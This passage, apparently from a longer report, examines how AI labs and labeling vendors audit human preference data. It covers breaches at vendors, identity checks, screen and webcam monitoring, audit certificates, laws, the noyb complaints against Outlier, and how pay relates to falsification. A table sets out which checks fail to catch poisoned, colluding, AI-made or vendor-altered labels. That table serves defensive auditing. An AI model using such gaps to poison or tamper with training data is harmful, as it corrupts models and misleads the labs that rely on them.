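Labelers are more likely to remember general facts about their work. The lab could ask whether they worked on the project that month, roughly how many tasks they did, and whether anyone told them to favor a certain kind of answer. If the vendor's file attributes 2,000 labels to someone who remembers doing about 50, the lab has good reason to investigate. Nobody seems to have tested such interviews on preference labelers, and people who rent out their accounts would have a reason to lie.

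### Intrusions at data vendors

The best-documented intrusion at a labeling vendor happened at Mercor in March 2026. A hacking group called TeamPCP had put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free tool that connects software to AI services, to steal passwords and other credentials. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that an extortion group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Lapsus$ published samples, including what looked like Slack messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI.

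Mercor finished its investigation in June and said that the breach affected sensitive information about a "very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that the effect on customer information was also very limited. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) cites a Wired report that the hackers may also have taken details of how leading models are trained. Meta has since ended its work with Mercor, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*.

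The exposure of data at Mercor is confirmed, but its scale is disputed. None of these accounts reports that anyone altered a label or other customer data. Mercor didn't say in its public summary whether the investigators looked for changes, or whether the stolen credentials would have allowed someone to make them.

Outsiders could open and sometimes edit some Scale AI documents, an exposure that Sacra's *Scale's Operational Edge and Risks* dates to June 2025. No break-in is known, and there is no public evidence that anyone changed or stole the documents.

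The lack of reported changes is only weak evidence that none occurred, because someone who altered labels would want nobody to know, whereas an extortion group has to announce what it stole to get paid. A Mercor customer that kept its own capture records could check its data by comparing the files it received after the intrusion with those records.

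## How labs and vendors audit preference data now

Labs publish very little about how they check the preference labels they buy, and the more detailed accounts are several years old. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors whom OpenAI had screened partly by comparing their choices with those of its own researchers. Any two contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. Meta's *Llama 2* paper (2023) reports a 31-question entry test that required candidates to match Meta's staff on more than 26 answers. That test would almost certainly exclude someone who clicked at random, but it can't detect someone who passes and later starts inventing labels.

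More recent documents from the labs contain less. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) lists human trainers as one source of data and mentions filtering for quality. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) covers how the company expects vendors to pay and treat workers. Neither gives an agreement rate, the number of known-answer tasks or the share of labels the lab rejected. Labs have good reason to keep the details of their checks secret, because publishing those details would help people evade the checks. This reason hardly applies to totals, such as the number of labelers removed, which *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reported.

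Contracts between labs and vendors are generally confidential, so outsiders usually can't see what agreement rate a vendor promises or what happens if it delivers false labels. Most of what outsiders know about current checks comes from vendors' own policies and from their workers.

### What vendors say they do

**Rules.** Outlier's *Community Guidelines* (2023) require workers on Scale AI's platform to complete tasks alone, without bots or outside tools unless an administrator requires them. Workers may not share, buy or sell accounts, hide their location with a VPN or discuss tasks outside approved channels. Those who break the rules can lose access to tasks or have their accounts disabled. Copying and chatbot use clearly violate these rules, but detecting them requires separate checks.

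**Identity checks.** AlgorithmWatch found that workers give a name, address, phone number, identity document and tax details to join Outlier. When its reporters let a stranger in Kenya open an account with a Spanish phone number, the system sent a code to that phone and then asked for a photo of an identity document, at which point the reporters stopped. This kind of check should block someone who has only a borrowed phone number, but it won't stop an account owner from passing it honestly and then renting the account out.

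Repeated face checks make it harder to rent out an account, because the owner has to be available whenever the platform asks for a new selfie. Scale's privacy policy allows these checks at signup and periodically afterwards, but the company hasn't published how many rented accounts the checks stop. A man complained to AlgorithmWatch that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, which is some evidence that its defenses work, though he didn't know which one had caught him.

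**Screen recording.** *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) summarizes Outlier's August 2026 notice on screen monitoring. On projects that use monitoring, the software takes a screenshot about once a minute and sometimes records video. The screenshots can include other tabs and private messages.

One screenshot a minute is enough to catch a careless cheat. If a labeler opens a chatbot on the same screen for ten seconds of each one-minute task, each screenshot has a one in six chance of showing it. Over 20 tasks, the chance that at least one screenshot shows the chatbot is about 97%. But the labeler can avoid this completely by using a phone, and screenshots don't reveal random clicking.

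**Webcams.** Invisible Technologies' *Privacy Policy* (2026) covers contractors who produce AI training data on its platform, Meridial. The company may record the full screen, measure mouse and keyboard activity, and use the worker's camera for face recognition and eye tracking. Some tasks require the camera. Eye tracking could show whether a labeler looked at both answers, which a time record can't. However, the policy gives no error rates, and a labeler can look at a text without thinking about it.

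The policy is also unclear about who can see screen recordings. One passage restricts them to designated quality and compliance staff at the company, but another lists them among the data the company may share with clients whose contracts require it. A lab could presumably negotiate for access, but the recordings would still come through the vendor.

Scale keeps ordinary screen images for seven days and screen video for 90, with exceptions such as investigations. Invisible Technologies keeps screen recordings for 14 days. In a six-week contract of the kind Lambert describes, a lab might not notice a problem until the end of the fifth week, when the model fails to improve. By then, Invisible Technologies would normally have deleted the recordings from the first three weeks. Keeping recordings longer would help an investigation, but it would also mean keeping images of workers' private messages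 longer.

**Reviewers, agreement and known answers.** Labelers' accounts confirm that vendors use layers of reviewers, and some reviewers, including OpenAI's contractors, have written instructions for spotting AI use. Much less is public about the numerical checks. Platforms mix in tasks with known answers and score labelers' agreement, but neither Outlier's guidelines nor Invisible Technologies' policy gives a threshold for removing someone. Without that threshold and the number of shared tasks, an outsider can't calculate how many false labels such a check would miss.

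### What certificates examine

Vendors commonly offer buyers evidence of an outside audit, usually a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate. These audits examine how a company manages its systems, but they don't require the auditor to test whether the people recorded as labelers made the labels.

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls. A Type 1 report covers their design on a given date, and a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period of months. The audit must cover security and can also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Processing integrity concerns whether a system handles data completely, accurately and with authorization. It is the area most relevant to label tampering, so a lab should check whether the vendor included it, and whether the report leaves out subcontractors, which the rules allow.

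An ISO 27001 certificate shows that a company has a system for managing information security risks, such as stolen passwords and excessive access rights. ISO 42001, published in 2023, is the equivalent standard for managing AI. Its controls cover the quality, provenance and preparation of data, so it appears more relevant to preference labels than ISO 27001. But an auditor can confirm, without rechecking any labels, that a vendor has a procedure for recording where they come from.

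A SOC 2 auditor might confirm that only five employees can edit finished files and that the system logs every edit. These controls make it harder for an intruder to alter labels, but the audit wouldn't reveal that one of the five had flipped 200 labels unless someone compared the log with the labelers' original choices. None of the three audits would detect random clicking, because the system would have stored and delivered each random choice correctly.

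### Laws and official guidance

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on AI defines common terms that labs can use for poisoning attacks and describes defenses, including ways to clean training data. It is voluntary and sets no standard that a batch of labels must meet.

The guidance closest to this problem is *AI Data Security*, which cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published jointly in May 2025. The agencies treat bought data as a supply chain risk. Their advice, which is also voluntary, is to track where data came from and use checksums to detect changes. They also recommend digitally signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign their revision. If labels were signed this way, a lab could see which data manager had changed a row.

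The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its most specific data rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and not to chatbots in general. Providers must manage how they collect and label training data, keep it as free of errors as possible, and take measures against data poisoning. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of these systems. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone that date to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

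Companies that offer general-purpose models have had lighter duties under the EU AI Act since August 2, 2025. Their technical documentation must cover where their training data came from, how they obtained and selected it, and what they did to detect unsuitable sources. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2, 2026. A regulator could therefore ask a lab how it checks its vendors, but the lab doesn't have to publish the answer, and the Act doesn't prescribe any test for false labels.

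In the United States, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves". The accord has four layers: controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*; see also Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). None of the four specifically covers data that a company buys.

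It is unclear whether the auditors will look at data suppliers. An auditor could reasonably treat a lab's checks on bought labels as an internal control. The signatories are AI companies, not labeling vendors, although one of them, Meta, owns 49% of Scale AI. An auditor hired by a lab could probably examine a vendor's records only if the vendor's contract allowed it.

### What each practice can catch

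The table compares the main audit practices across five kinds of false label. "Careless" labels come from annotators who click without reading. Certificates have no column because they don't test labels.

| Labels | Identity checks | Screen or webcam monitoring | Reviewers | Agreement scores | Known-answer tasks | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | Nothing | Perhaps, with eye tracking | Poor written reasons | Yes, with enough shared pairs | Yes | A trial of known-answer tasks with 90 people; an agreement test that caught 13 of 25 anomalous voters |
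| AI-made | Nothing | A chatbot on the screen, but not on a phone | Some AI-written reasons | Seldom, since a copier can outscore an expert | Seldom, if the tasks are easy | Tests of typing and pasting in surveys; none on a vendor's labels |
| Colluding | Some duplicate accounts | Shared answers on the screen | Copied written reasons | No, copying raises the score | Yes, unless the group has identified the tasks | Mostly simulations |
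| Poisoned | Nothing directly, but many accounts cost more | Almost nothing | Only if a reviewer notices the target | Only if a few accounts gave most of the false labels | Only if a task covers the target | Experiments with labels that researchers planted |
| Vendor-altered | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, if the change comes after review | Nothing, if the vendor calculates them | Only tasks that the lab hides from the vendor | Signs of copying by staff at survey firms; none for labels |

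The evidence is strongest for agreement scores and known-answer tasks, but it comes from small trials and public websites. Vendors describe identity checks and monitoring at much greater length, but Scale and Invisible Technologies publish neither detection rates nor false-alarm rates for them. Monitoring might still work well, and a vendor could test this by paying a few trusted people to cheat in agreed ways and counting how many it catches.

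The lower rows are weaker partly because most of these practices check one labeler at a time, and the vendor runs them itself. A vendor that applied all of them perfectly would probably deliver more useful data, but a small number of poisoned labels could still get through.

### The complaints over Outlier

On October 27, 2026, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints with European regulators over some of these practices at Outlier, under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, reports that noyb filed two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands, each on behalf of an individual worker. Scale AI has no main office in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead.

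In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb accuses Scale of collecting huge amounts of personal data through trackers. These are small programs on a web page that send information about its users to other companies, in this case allegedly including TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook. The complaints also cover repeated face and identity checks by a company called Persona, and workers who asked for their own data and, noyb says, got no answer.

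According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), the Dutch complaint relies on a recording of one worker's network traffic on May 22, 2026, which showed connections to trackers from seven services. The French complaint alleges that one of them, Fullstory, logged cursor movements and keyboard input. The recording is good evidence that the worker's browser contacted the trackers, but it doesn't show whether the contact was illegal or whether the same thing happened to every worker.

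Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said it discloses its practices, requires contributors' consent, and uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. It also said the screen recorder is a separate tool that contributors turn on themselves. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

Scale's published documents complicate its defense. Popular AI points out that Scale's privacy policy describes sharing personal information with advertising and social media networks for marketing, so the dispute seems to be at least partly about whether such sharing is lawful, not whether it happens. In its screen-monitoring notice, Scale relies on "legitimate interests" rather than consent as its legal basis under the GDPR. That basis requires a company to weigh its needs against people's rights. Workers can refuse the screen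 recorder, but then can't do paid work on projects that require it.

Two of the three practices in the complaints could help detect false labels. A record of typing and cursor movement could help catch an AI agent, and a second selfie could expose a rented account. A TikTok tracker seems unlikely to do either. If regulators banned only the advertising trackers, Scale would probably lose nothing it needs to check labels. A ruling against keystroke logging or repeated face checks would make fraud harder to detect, and Scale would have to show that less intrusive methods don't work as well.

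Sending task details to advertisers could also conflict with the confidentiality that Scale says it wants to protect. Outlier forbids workers from sharing project information with outsiders. If a tracker sends an outside company the address or title of a task page, as noyb alleges, it may disclose some of that information.

### Monitoring and wrongful dismissal

A preference label contains almost no evidence about how someone made it. Monitoring labelers with recordings can supply some of that evidence, and the recordings can also help honest labelers who are accused of cheating. Monitoring may also deter cheating. Olbrich found that recording interviews reduced errors that were probably deliberate. Workers don't always object to being recorded. DeMatteis and colleagues describe an early test of recorded interviews in which about 87% of the interviewers were positive or neutral about using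 recordings to detect falsification.

Survey organizations tend to monitor less than these vendors' policies allow, though. Supervisors at telephone centers usually listen to 5% to 15% of interviews, and organizations that record face-to-face interviews more often record selected questions than the whole conversation. The interviewers know that someone may be listening, but they don't know when. A labeling vendor could copy this by recording a random tenth of each labeler's sessions. It would catch fewer isolated cases of cheating, but a labeler who cheated in each of 30 sessions would still have about a 96% chance of being recorded at least once.

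The main argument against constant monitoring is that it creates many chances for false accusations. Under Outlier's notice, automated detections can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single capture. Scale hasn't published the software's error rate, but suppose, for illustration, that it wrongly flags one image in 100,000. A labeler who works 29 hours a week, the median in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, generates about 1,740 images. A thousand such labelers generate 1.74 million, so about 17 of them would be falsely flagged each week. A person should therefore review each flag before anyone loses pay.

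A human check can't always settle whether data was falsified. In US Census Bureau surveys of the 1980s, reinterviews failed to confirm about one in six suspected cases, and a labeling vendor has no respondents to reinterview. DeMatteis and colleagues advise caution in claiming falsification and cite proposals for avoiding "witch-hunting" in investigations.

An accused labeler may also have little evidence to defend themselves with. Outlier's guidelines forbid workers to take screenshots or keep records of tasks, so the evidence stays with the company that made the accusation. According to DeleteMe, which sells privacy services and isn't a neutral source, Outlier's terms let it withhold pay during an investigation and close an account without notice, and they provide no clear way to appeal nonpayment. Invisible Technologies promises human review of bans and fraud flags but doesn't report in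 its policy how often reviews reverse them. The company also keeps data about bans indefinitely, so a mistaken ban could stay on someone's record for years.

European law may soon give labelers more protection. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to adopt into national law by December 2, 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. It also gives workers a right to an explanation and a review. These rules respond to a weakness in the GDPR, which relies mainly on individuals to enforce their own rights. Researchers cited by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, argue that workers need collective rights as well as individual ones when their employer has much more power than they do. It took a specialist group and technical researchers to bring the Outlier complaints, which illustrates how hard it is for workers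 to enforce their rights alone.

The monitoring software may create a separate privacy risk. Researchers from three US universities signed up as an employer and a worker on nine common workplace monitoring programs, including Hubstaff and Time Doctor 2. Fortune (2026) reports that some of the most common programs shared names, email addresses and other personal data with outside companies without clearly disclosing it. Three of the nine could track a worker's precise location at any time, according to Northeastern University. The study didn't examine labeling vendors, but a vendor that requires workers to install such a program should find out where the program sends their data.

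### Pay and falsification

DeMatteis and colleagues use a model from financial crime research in which fraud requires pressure, opportunity and a way to justify the act to oneself. Monitoring reduces only the opportunity. Low pay and impossible deadlines can increase the pressure, and they make cheating easier to justify.

Data workers have reasons to feel this pressure. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% received pay for that time. Someone who earns the median $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight hours unpaid averages about $11.75 an hour. Outlier pays by the task, so a worker who skims can make up some of the loss. The survey didn't measure cheating, and a union that wants better pay helped run it.

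Survey research gives some support to the idea that pay affects falsification, but the results are mixed:

- Interviewers in sub-Saharan Africa named poor pay as a reason they might invent data. This is what they said about their motives, and they also had an interest in higher pay.
- In a German study, face-to-face interviewers paid by the interview recorded fewer names when they asked about respondents' friends and contacts than telephone interviewers paid by the hour. Each name led to more questions, so leaving names out saved work. But the telephone interviewers also had closer supervision, which could explain the difference.
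- Among telephone interviewers alone, another study found no difference between the two kinds of pay in how they handled questions that lead to follow-ups.
- Landrock's experiment assigned the kind of pay at random. It made no difference to the real interviews and was related only to how varied the invented answers were. Since Landrock told the interviewers to invent data, the experiment can't show whether pay makes people more likely to cheat.

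None of these studies tested whether a higher wage reduces falsification. The evidence on experience is more consistent and shows that newer interviewers are more likely to falsify. Experienced interviewers who cheat tend to invent only part of an interview or falsely record a household as ineligible. If labelers behave similarly, a vendor that replaces its workforce every few weeks will have more false labels and should check newcomers more closely.

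A vendor could test the effect of pay fairly cheaply. It could randomly assign labelers on the same project to hourly or per-task pay, or give some of them more time for each comparison, and then compare the groups' accuracy on known-answer tasks that look like ordinary work. With 5,000 such answers per group, spread over a few hundred labelers, a drop in accuracy from 95% to 93% would be hard to explain by chance. The vendor would then know whether changing how it pays labelers produces more honest labels than monitoring them does.
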